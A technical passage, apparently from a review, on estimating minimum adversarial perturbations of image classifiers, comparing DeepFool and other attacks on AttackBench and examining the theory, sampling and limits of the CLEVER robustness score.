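DeepFool's median perturbation is the longest in every column. It is about 1.7 times as long as the best attack's on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, 3.4 times on the standard one and 4.2 times on the MNIST network. Results were similar on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, which has quite a different architecture from the other networks, with 0.29 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool.

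The second digit of these figures deserves some caution. Another table in the same paper lists DeepFool at 0.19 instead of 0.26 on a standard WideResNet-28-10, the design used for the CIFAR-10 column. SuperDeepFool's developers also ran the comparison themselves. Even without SuperDeepFool, results from five attacks by other groups show that DeepFool's perturbations are much too long.

### An error that changes from network to network

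DeepFool's error varies between networks, which matters when ranking them. The clearest evidence comes from an appendix to *SuperDeepFool* on the value of line searches. It covers one standard CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones, labelled A, B and C here. The last column gives the range across DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search | Four other attacks with line search |
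|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10–0.12 |
| A | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71–1.10 |
| B | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.93–1.03 |
| C | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.04–1.08 |

DeepFool ranks B as more robust than C, while SuperDeepFool and the four other attacks rank C as more robust. Adding a line search doesn't correct DeepFool's ranking, because its error on B is mostly in the direction of the perturbation. On C, DeepFool with a line search comes within 9% of the shortest result. Whether DeepFool appears to be a good estimator therefore depends on which of the two networks is tested.

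DeepFool can also exaggerate how much a design choice improves robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median perturbation under every attack, but DeepFool's more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90, while SuperDeepFool's rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and DDN's from 0.16 to 0.25.

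Curvature is a likely cause of DeepFool's error, because the method's steps are exact when the margin is linear. Adversarially trained networks tend to be flatter. One measure of curvature, which divides the rate of change of the gradient by the gradient's size, averaged 74 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 4.3 for one trained on DDN's examples. On ImageNet, DeepFool's error was also smaller on the adversarially trained network. In the pooling experiment, however, max-pooling lowered the same measure of curvature from 22.8 to 14.9, while DeepFool's perturbations went from 2.5 to 4.3 times the length of SuperDeepFool's. Average curvature at the input evidently isn't enough to predict the error, so a user can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

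This affects studies that take DeepFool's length as the distance to the boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to follow networks through training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The average length jumped in the first epoch, then fell as standard training went on. It stayed much higher with adversarial training, which they tried on two of the datasets. This gap is probably real, since adversarially trained networks are several times more robust against every attack in the tables above. The slow decline late in standard training is less certain, because a gradual change in DeepFool's error could produce or hide part of it. Mickisch and colleagues call it crucial to check DeepFool's lengths with other strong attacks or formal verification.

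### AttackBench's ranking

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, using default settings. Each could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (which compute the logits) and backward passes (which compute gradients) together. The benchmark records the shortest successful perturbation seen during a run, even if the attack returns a different one.

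The optimality score compares an attack with an imaginary best attack, whose length for each image is the shortest that any implementation found. The score starts from a curve of robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly when perturbations may have up to a given length $\varepsilon$. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves less area under it. With $\rho$ for the accuracy on unperturbed images, $A$ for the area under the attack's curve and $A^*$ for the area under the best attack's curve, the score on one network is

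$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

Both areas are measured from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, the perturbation length at which the best attack's curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the best attack on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over several networks and report the averages as percentages.

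The area under a curve equals the average perturbation length found, counting images the network already misclassifies as 0 and capping every length at $\varepsilon_0$. A middling score can go with a large error in length. Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1, the best average length is 0.2 and an attack's average is 0.5. The attack then scores (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.2), or 62.5%, although its average length is 2.5 times the best.

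In L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN averaged 92.9% and FMN 90.8%. DeepFool averaged 40.6% in Foolbox and 32.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and Cinà and colleagues list both among the five worst performers. The averages hide large differences between networks:

| Network | Original code | Foolbox | ART | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 98.9 |
| Certified defence | 58.0 | 57.6 | 44.9 | 88.7 |
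| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1 | 27.1 | 19.8 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 98.4 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 95.8 |

The last network's gradients mislead the attack, which is a different problem from the two errors in this section. Leaving that network out raises Foolbox's average to about 50% and ART's to about 40%, but DeepFool still ranks no higher than 27th out of 42 L2 implementations on any network.

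DeepFool uses far less computation than competing attacks, which partly explains its ranking. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version used about 160 passes per image, while DDN used the full 2,000. A high success rate also doesn't mean that DeepFool's perturbations are close to the minimum. On the network with confidence-calibrated training, Foolbox's version changed the class of every image but scored only 27.1%.

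ART's version, however, used the whole budget on the undefended network and succeeded on only 78% of the images, plausibly because its default overshoot is so small that a run can approach the boundary slowly for many iterations without crossing it.

Other attacks show even wider gaps between implementations. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.6% with its original code and 66.2% in Foolbox, slightly below DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 96.0% in one library and 65.3% in another. For APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size, the L1 score fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced this drop to ART's default of restarting the attack five times instead of once, which uses up the passes before the search reaches small perturbations. They also found programming errors, including one that crashes Torchattacks' DeepFool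 on certain labels. An attack's poor result may therefore be due to one library's code.

Several people who built AttackBench also designed attacks that do well in it, including DDN and FMN. The scoring rule is public and treats every attack alike, so this overlap calls for mild caution at most. The benchmark's 2024 list doesn't include SuperDeepFool, so it provides no independent check on that attack's figures.

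### How close the best attacks come to the truth

The perturbation lengths from AttackBench's best attack are upper bounds on the minimum, so adding new attacks can lower these lengths but never raise them. Pintor and colleagues' results show how far they might fall. In the table of attacks above, the shortest median on the robust MNIST network was 1.26. Pintor and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained by the same method and got a median of 0.79 with DDN by choosing its settings separately for each image.

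Only a verifier can establish how much smaller a perturbation could be. In the comparison by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack exceeded the proved minimum by about 10% on average. Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples with their verifier than a strong gradient-based attack did. Neither comparison included DeepFool, and the first used a very small network, so 10% is not a safe estimate for a large one.

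The true minimum is never larger than the smallest known perturbation that changes the classifier's decision, so DeepFool overshoots the true minimum by at least as much as it overshoots the best attack's result. On the standard ImageNet network, for example, DeepFool's median perturbation is at least 3.4 times the true median.

### Checks to run on a DeepFool result

**A line search** comes first because it needs no gradients. It starts with two points, the original image and the adversarial one, and repeatedly classifies the point halfway between them. If the midpoint has the new class, it replaces the point on the adversarial side, and otherwise it replaces the point on the original side. Ten halvings locate a change of class to within 0.1% of the starting distance. Points between two valid images are always valid, so no clipping is necessary. If the class changes more than once along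 the line, the search finds only one of the changes, but the final point on the adversarial side is always a real adversarial example.

This step shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% on the four CIFAR-10 networks in the appendix to *SuperDeepFool*. It barely affected DDN and ALMA, and FAB and FMN already include a search of this kind. A comparison between plain DeepFool and one of these attacks therefore reflects both the difference in search method and DeepFool's lack of this final step.

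**Restarts.** DeepFool has no random component, so running it twice from the same image gives the same answer. Mickisch and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images on which DeepFool had failed and tried again until it succeeded. This can also find shorter perturbations for images on which it succeeded the first time, as long as their length is measured from the original image and not the noisy one. Another kind of restart runs DeepFool against one rival class at a time and keeps the shortest result. This removes the waste that occurs when DeepFool changes targets halfway, but it takes one run per class. FAB has a version that works this way.

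The second attack should search differently from DeepFool. DDN is a sensible choice for L2, and FMN covers L1, L2 and L-infinity. SuperDeepFool needs the least computation, but it shares DeepFool's steps and is more likely to fail on the same inputs. A fixed-budget attack can also be used. Cinà and colleagues start it at an L2 budget of 1, then double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success until the smallest successful budget lies between two values, and then narrow that range. Used this way, APGD matched DDN's average of 92.9%.

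Any attack needs enough iterations. On the robust MNIST network, cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its median perturbation four times as large. The same cut lowered FMN's success rate from 89% to 68%.

For each image, the shortest successful perturbation found by any attack gives the tightest available upper bound on the minimum. Using only the attack with the best average ignores any shorter perturbations that other attacks found. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of length 0.4 and 0.7 on two images, and another finds 0.6 and 0.5. Both attacks average 0.55, but taking the shorter perturbation for each image gives an average of 0.45.

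The gain can be large on real networks too. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, then compared the best run for each image with the best single setting for the whole dataset. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using the best run per image lowered the median L2 length of the perturbation from 0.86 to 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 0.77 to 0.66 for FAB and from 0.67 to 0.61 for FMN. DDN improved only from 0.66 to 0.64. The gap between the largest and smallest medians of the four attacks shrank from 0.20 to 0.06.

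That kind of agreement is encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues warn that attacks built on similar assumptions can all fail on the same network. If a third attack barely changes the per-image minimum, further attacks of the same kind are unlikely to lower it much. If the network is small enough for a verifier, the remaining computing time is better used to run the verifier on a few dozen images, starting from the shortest known lengths.

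## Computing a CLEVER score

Successful attacks give an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, while CLEVER estimates a lower bound. It divides the margin by an estimate of the fastest rate at which the margin can fall near the input. If the margin is 2 and moving the input by one unit can lower it by at most 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can bring it to zero.

### The lower bound and its proof

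Let $m_k$ be the margin over rival class $k$, and let $B_p(x_0,R)$ be the L-p ball of radius $R$ around the input. The local Lipschitz constant of the margin is the steepest rate at which it can change anywhere in that ball. For a differentiable margin, this is the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches there:

$$L_k(R)=\max_{x\in B_p(x_0,R)}\|\nabla m_k(x)\|_q.$$

Take any change $\delta$ of length at most $R$. The straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$ stays inside the ball. Adding up the margin's slope along this line, and using Hölder's inequality at each point of it, gives

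$$m_k(x_0+\delta)=m_k(x_0)+\int_0^1\nabla m_k(x_0+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt\;\ge\;m_k(x_0)-L_k(R)\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side stays positive while $\|\delta\|_p$ is below $m_k(x_0)/L_k(R)$, so rival $k$ cannot overtake the predicted class within that distance. The argument covers only changes of length $R$ or less, so the bound can't be larger than $R$. Taking the smallest ratio over all rivals gives

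$$\Delta_p(x_0)\;\ge\;\min\left\{\min_k\frac{m_k(x_0)}{L_k(R)},\;R\right\}.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this bound in 2017 for networks with continuous gradients. Weng and colleagues derived it again from the definition of a Lipschitz constant and extended it to ReLU networks. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and is undefined there. But a straight line between two inputs crosses only finitely many of these jumps, so the proof works on each piece of the line separately. The largest one-sided slope in any direction replaces the largest gradient norm.

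A single constant for the whole input space would be more convenient, because it would only have to be computed once. Szegedy and colleagues had bounded such a global constant by multiplying the constants of the layers. Hein and Andriushchenko object that a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep in the narrow transitions between classes, so the transitions determine the global constant even for inputs far from them. On their networks with one hidden layer, the local constant gave guarantees up to eight times as large as those from the global constant. The test classifier has no finite global constant, because its gradient grows without limit as the input moves away from the centre.

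$L_k(R)$ is hard to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robust network design, explains that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Attention layers are smooth, so their slope is still bounded inside a ball of fixed radius. Computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it for networks with one hidden layer, but the work increases rapidly with depth because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment.

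An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough to prove a lower bound on the smallest perturbation, since dividing by a number that is too large only makes the result smaller. Methods such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compute these upper bounds for deeper networks. CLEVER estimates the constant instead, which lets it run on large networks but means its score is not a proven bound.

### The effect of the radius

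For the test classifier, the largest gradient norm in any L2 ball is easy to compute exactly, so the bound has no sampling error. The margin at (1, 0.5) is 2, and the true minimum perturbation is 0.350.

| Radius R | Largest gradient norm in the ball | Margin divided by it | Bound after the cap at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.20 | 0.384 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 6.71 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
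| 1 | 12.17 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 44.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Every value in the last column is a correct lower bound, but changing only $R$ from 0.3 to 5 changes the bound more than sixfold. A large ball contains steep regions that no short perturbation would pass through, and these lower the bound. The cap is necessary because the ratio can exceed the true minimum. This happens in the first row, where the ratio is 0.384, because it uses only gradients within 0.1 of the input and the margin gets steeper further out.

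Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem takes the best bound over all radii, and in their experiments they searched for it by repeated halving. On the test classifier, the best radius and the bound it gives are both 0.298 to three decimal places, about 15% below the true minimum. CLEVER uses one radius that the user fixes in advance. A search would need new gradient samples for each radius, and taking the largest of the estimated scores would favour estimates that happened to be too high.

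An attack can provide a sensible starting value for $R$. A correct lower bound can't exceed the length of a perturbation that changes the decision, so there's no reason to set $R$ above that length. On the test classifier, DeepFool with a line search found a perturbation of length 0.353. Setting $R=0.353$ gives a bound of 0.281, compared with 0.045 at $R=5$.

### Estimating the constant from samples

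The targeted score, for a single rival class, takes these steps:

1. Compute the margin over the target class at the original input.
2. Draw a batch of points uniformly at random from the ball of radius $R$.
3. At each point, compute the margin's gradient by backpropagation and take its dual norm. Keep only the largest norm in the batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many batches, which gives a list of batch maxima.
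5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list and take its upper endpoint, $\hat a$, as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
6. Return the margin divided by $\hat a$, or $R$ if that is smaller.

The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all the rival classes.

Fitting a distribution to the batch maxima is meant to estimate how far the true maximum gradient norm lies above the observed ones. Without the fit, one could use the largest observed norm. That value can never exceed the true constant, so the score could overestimate the true ratio by an unknown amount but never underestimate it.

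The justification for the fit is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of $n$ independent draws from some distribution, and let $n$ grow. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape, the shape must belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint $a$. With a scale $b$ and a shape parameter $c$, the probability that a maximum is at most $y$ is

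$$G(y)=\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\}\quad\text{for }y<a,$$

and 1 from $a$ upwards. The fit uses maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the $a$, $b$ and $c$ under which the observed batch maxima would be most probable.

On the test classifier with $R=0.5$, the three parameters follow from the geometry of the ball. The gradient norm reaches its maximum, 8.254, on the ball's edge. For batches of 1,024 points, the maxima approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 8.254, scale 0.053 and shape 1.5. A typical batch maximum is about 8.21, and a good fit to several hundred such maxima would give an endpoint close to 8.254. The fit adds little in two dimensions, because the largest of half a million sampled gradient norms would typically be within 0.001 of the endpoint. Random points cover the ball far more thinly in higher dimensions, such as the 784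 of an MNIST image or the 150,528 of the ImageNet inputs that Weng and colleagues consider.

Wood and Zhang had already fitted an endpoint in this way in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (1996), to estimate Lipschitz constants for global optimisation algorithms. They computed slopes between pairs of points, kept the largest slope from each sample of fixed size, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and used its location parameter as the estimate. Weng and colleagues replaced the slopes with gradient norms and applied the method to networks with thousands of inputs instead of functions of one variable.

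They also ran the slope method for comparison. On the MNIST convolutional network with a random target class, it gave an average L2 score of 9.6 before capping, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations averaging 2.0, so the method must have badly underestimated the constant. This is expected in high dimensions, because the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the margin changes fastest, and the slope along it is therefore much smaller than the gradient's norm.

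The theorem does not fully justify its use in CLEVER. The gradient norm is bounded inside the ball, which rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family, because the maxima of some bounded quantities converge to it. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family for its finite endpoint and checked the choice on data.

The other gap concerns ReLU networks, whose gradient takes only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues show this for one hidden layer, where each unit cuts the input space in two and the gradient is constant within each resulting region. Three units and two inputs, for example, give at most seven regions. The maximum of a large enough sample therefore equals the largest of these values, and its distribution has no smooth limiting shape. A real network has so many regions that the samples may still look continuous, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their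 maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution.

### The goodness-of-fit test

Weng and colleagues tested the fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed maxima and the fitted curve. At the 5% significance level, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 98% of images with every network, norm and type of target except one MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, where the share ranged from 93.3% to 98.2%.

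The fitted curves therefore follow the observed maxima closely, but the test is lenient because the parameters were estimated from the same data. If the distribution were right and its parameters were known beforehand, about 5% of images should fail by chance, and far fewer did. The test also covers only the range of the observed maxima, while CLEVER depends on an endpoint beyond that range. Curves with different endpoints can fit the observed maxima almost equally well, particularly when the shape parameter is large.

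### Settings and running time

The original experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points and a radius of 5. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, one batch took 2.9 seconds for the ImageNet network MobileNet, 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, also ImageNet networks. At that rate, a ResNet-50 score takes about 42 minutes for each image and target class. Each score requires 512,000 gradients, while DeepFool needed about 23 per image on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

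An untargeted score repeats the procedure for each rival class. With ImageNet's 999 rivals, this would take about 29 days per image for ResNet-50 at the original settings. *CLEVER*, the code repository of huanzhang12, suggests using only the class with the second-highest probability, because it is usually one of the easiest to reach. This shortcut can only raise the score, so, as with DeepFool's limit on classes, it's worth trying a few more classes on a sample of images.

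Weng and colleagues computed scores from 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches and found that 50 or 100 usually gave about the same result as 500. The exception was again the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, where the score kept changing as they added batches. They advise starting with a small number and doubling it until the score settles, which would cut the time for ResNet-50 to about four minutes if 50 batches suffice. A stable score could still be wrong if the steepest points occupy such a small part of the ball that no batch includes them.

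The radius of 5 is harder to justify as a general setting. In L2, a distance of 5 is a typical change of 0.18 per pixel on MNIST, 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet, with pixel values in a range of width 1. The same radius therefore allows much heavier noise on MNIST than on ImageNet. In L-infinity, valid images are at most 1 apart, yet the paper gives the same radius for all its experiments. Hein and Andriushchenko note that one may restrict the maximum to the valid images in the ball, but CLEVER's published algorithm samples from the whole ball.

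Uniform sampling in high dimensions also puts nearly all the points close to the ball's surface. For an L2 ball of radius 5 in 784 dimensions, fewer than one point in seven million lies within 4.9 of the centre. The gradients are therefore sampled almost entirely at a distance of about 5, even when the nearest decision boundary is at a distance of 1. A smaller radius moves the samples closer to the region a minimum perturbation would cross.

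The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module implements both versions of the score for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It sets no defaults for the number of batches, the batch size, the radius or the norm, so two users who report its CLEVER score may have computed quite different quantities.

The module first creates a pool of random points and then takes its batches from the pool. The pool factor, which is ten by default, sets the pool's size as a multiple of the batch size. With a batch size of 1,024, the pool holds 10,240 points, a fiftieth of what the original procedure draws. The steepest point in the pool will be the maximum of many batches, so extra batches add little information and the maxima are no longer independent, although the fit requires them to be. Increasing the pool factor fixes this but requires more computation.

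Scores also vary between runs because the points are random. Repeating the calculation with several random seeds on a few images shows how much they vary, but it doesn't reveal an error that affects every run, such as one caused by an unsuitable radius.

### The 2018 results

The code repository includes an example that uses a ResNet-50, 100 batches of 512 points, and one ImageNet photograph of a bustard, a large ground-living bird. The L2 scores are 0.132 for ptarmigan, the second-ranked class; 0.612 for pay-phone, a randomly chosen class; and 0.644 for chickadee, the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached those classes with perturbations of length 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853, so the scores are 75% to 83% of the attack's lengths. Ptarmigan, the other ground bird, is by far the easiest target by both measures.

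Weng and colleagues made the same comparison on eleven networks. Four were trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, and the other three were the ImageNet networks. Each set of four had a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One defended version used defensive distillation, and the other used bounded ReLUs, whose output cannot exceed a fixed limit.

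The table gives average untargeted results for 100 test images per dataset. The L2 attack is Carlini and Wagner's. The L-infinity attack is an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. It found smaller L-infinity perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack on all eight networks.

| Network | L2 attack | L2 CLEVER | L-infinity attack | L-infinity CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
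| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

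All the average CLEVER scores are below the attack's average perturbation length, as they should be if CLEVER estimates a lower bound. They are 28% to 87% of that length in L2 and 8% to 31% in L-infinity. For some individual ImageNet images, however, the score exceeds the length of the attack's perturbation.

A large gap between score and attack may mean that a stronger attack has yet to be found, as Weng and colleagues suggest, but it can just as well come from CLEVER. On the test classifier with $R=5$, the exact bound is nearly eight times smaller than the minimum perturbation, so a large gap would remain even with the best possible attack. Because the gaps in L2 were small, Weng and colleagues described Carlini and Wagner's attack as nearly optimal, but this conclusion holds only if the scores are true lower bounds.

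They also conclude that CLEVER scores match the attack results on which networks are more robust, but the match is only partial. Distillation raised both the L2 attack distance and the L2 score on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and bounded ReLUs lowered both on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, bounded ReLUs lowered the attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337 but raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833. The undefended convolutional network has the lowest L2 score of the four MNIST networks but the second-largest attack distance.

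For the ImageNet networks, the average L2 results with random target classes, over 100 images, come out in opposite orders:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The attack's three averages are close together, so their ranking could easily change with other images or a better attack. CLEVER's highest average, 0.466, is more than 50% higher than its lowest, 0.299, which would make Inception-v3 look clearly more robust than ResNet-50. The attack results don't support a difference that large. The ratio of CLEVER score to attack distance evidently varies between networks, as DeepFool's error does. A higher score alone is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

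### Second-order CLEVER

The first-order bound is pessimistic because it lets the margin fall at its steepest rate all the way from the input to the boundary, even though the gradient at the input itself is available and usually smaller. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive a second bound that starts from the actual gradient and limits how fast it can change. (The same paper adapts CLEVER to networks with non-differentiable input layers, using a technique called BPDA.)

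The bound requires the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For a twice-differentiable margin $m$, Taylor's theorem gives a point on the line from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$, at some fraction $s$ of the way, for which

$$m(x_0+\delta)=m(x_0)+\nabla m(x_0)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x_0+s\delta)\,\delta.$$

Write $\gamma$ for the margin $m(x_0)$ and $b$ for the dual norm of the gradient at $x_0$. Let $a$ be the largest value in the ball of the Hessian's norm $\|H\|_{p,q}$, which is the greatest dual norm that $H$ can produce from a vector of L-p length 1. Hölder's inequality then limits both of the later terms:

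$$m(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\;\gamma-b\,\|\delta\|_p-\tfrac12\,a\,\|\delta\|_p^2.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at the positive root of a quadratic equation, so the lower bound is

$$\min\left\{\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a},\;R\right\}.$$

On the test classifier, $\gamma=2$ and $b=4.472$. The Hessian is the same at every point, with −2 and −8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $a=8$ in L2. The bound is $(-4.472+\sqrt{20+32})/8=0.342$, which is 2% below the true minimum of 0.350. It is the same for $R=0.5$ and $R=5$, whereas the first-order bound drops from 0.242 to 0.045. The test classifier is an unusually favourable case because its margin is quadratic, so the curvature is constant and a larger ball doesn't increase $a$.

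The theorem as printed defines $b$ with the $p$-norm, but the proof uses the dual norm $q$. The two are the same in L2, the only case in the paper's experiments, so the error doesn't affect them. Implementations for other norms need the dual norm, as in the proof. In L-infinity on the test classifier, the dual norm of the gradient is 6 and $a$ is 10, which gives 0.272, equal to the true minimum. The printed version would use 4 instead of 6 and give 0.348, which is too large to be a lower bound.

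For a real network, $a$ is as hard to compute as the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues estimate it with the same sampling procedure. In L2 the Hessian's norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Power iteration finds this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until the vector's direction settles, which takes more computation at each sampled point than one gradient. The batch maxima and the reverse Weibull fit then work as before.

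The method suits smooth activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus. It makes no sense on a ReLU network, where the gradient changes only in jumps and the Hessian is therefore zero wherever it exists. As $a$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the margin divided by the gradient norm at the input, which is the linear estimate that was too long for the test classifier.

Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10 with 72.6% accuracy, using 100 batches of 200 points for each. The table shows average L2 results.

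| Target class | Carlini–Wagner attack | First-order score | Second-order score | Images where second-order is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-ranked | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |
| Random | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |

The second-order score was better mainly for the second-ranked class, where the boundary is closest. On the 82% of images where it was higher, it exceeded the first-order score by 58% on average. For random targets it was usually lower. One likely reason is that the curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so an extreme curvature somewhere in the ball lowers the score more when the boundary is further away.

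If the constants were exact, both formulas would give lower bounds, and one could keep the larger for each image. But the constants are estimated, so the larger score may just have the greater error. The improvement on the test classifier also didn't carry over to this network, where the average scores from both formulas were only 14% to 26% of the attack's distances.

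## Testing whether CLEVER gives a lower bound

A CLEVER score can exceed the minimum perturbation if sampling underestimates the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose the only gradient sampled on the test classifier is the one at the input, which has norm 4.472. The score is then 2/4.472 = 0.447, although a perturbation of length 0.350 changes the decision. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His paper is about networks with misleading gradients, but the problem also arises when every gradient is accurate.

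Even the exact constant usually gives a value well below the minimum perturbation. Underestimating the constant raises the score, but often not enough to push it past the minimum. Whether a score is a lower bound depends on which of these two errors is larger, and that varies between networks.

### Steep regions that random points miss

A random point in a high-dimensional ball is far from the centre but only a short distance from it along any particular direction. In an L2 ball of radius $R$ with $d$ inputs, the typical (root-mean-square) distance along a fixed direction is $R/\sqrt{d+2}$. For a radius of 5, this is about 0.09 with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and 0.013 with the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet network. Among 512,000 random ImageNet points, the largest distance along a given direction would be only about 0.06. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the decisions of Weng and colleagues'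 ImageNet networks with perturbations averaging 0.19 to 0.84, depending on the network and target. The samples therefore tend to fall well short of the decision boundary along the direction of such a perturbation.

A classifier with a single ReLU shows what can go wrong. Let $t$ be the distance moved along one fixed direction, and let the margin be

$$m=1-t-9\max(0,\,t-0.1).$$

The margin falls at a rate of 1 until $t=0.1$ and at a rate of 10 after that, so it reaches zero at $t=0.19$. This is the minimum perturbation however many other inputs the classifier has. The number of inputs does affect how many random points land in the steep region:

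| Number of inputs | Typical movement along the direction | Random points in the steep region | Score with R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 49% | 0.1 |
| 784 | 0.18 | 29% | 0.1 |
| 3,072 | 0.09 | 13% | 0.1 |
| 150,528 | 0.013 | fewer than 1 in 100 trillion | 1.0 |

In the last row, every sampled gradient has norm 1, and the score is more than five times the true minimum. The score stays at exactly 1.0 as batches are added, so it appears to have converged. The gradients are still usable, since DeepFool's first step crosses the boundary and a line search then shortens the perturbation to 0.19.

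*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), a general statistics paper, explains why more data can't remove this risk. Unless the sample covers every possible input, it can't give an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steeper between the sampled points. It can give a lower confidence bound, a value that the constant exceeds with a stated probability. CLEVER needs an upper bound, because a lower bound on the constant only limits how large the true ratio can be. The paper also suggests using the lower confidence bound as an estimate and reducing the confidence level, which makes the estimate more likely to exceed the constant, but never certain to.

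The local Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that it is hard even to approximate in the L1 and L-infinity norms. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The result covers only deterministic algorithms and worst-case networks, so a random method such as CLEVER may still do well on trained networks, but a general accuracy guarantee looks unlikely for any fast method.

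### How far the fit can extrapolate

In high dimensions, the true maximum gradient norm can lie too far above the observed norms for the reverse Weibull fit to extrapolate to it. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions and the geometry of the ball, and the published experiments don't isolate the effect.

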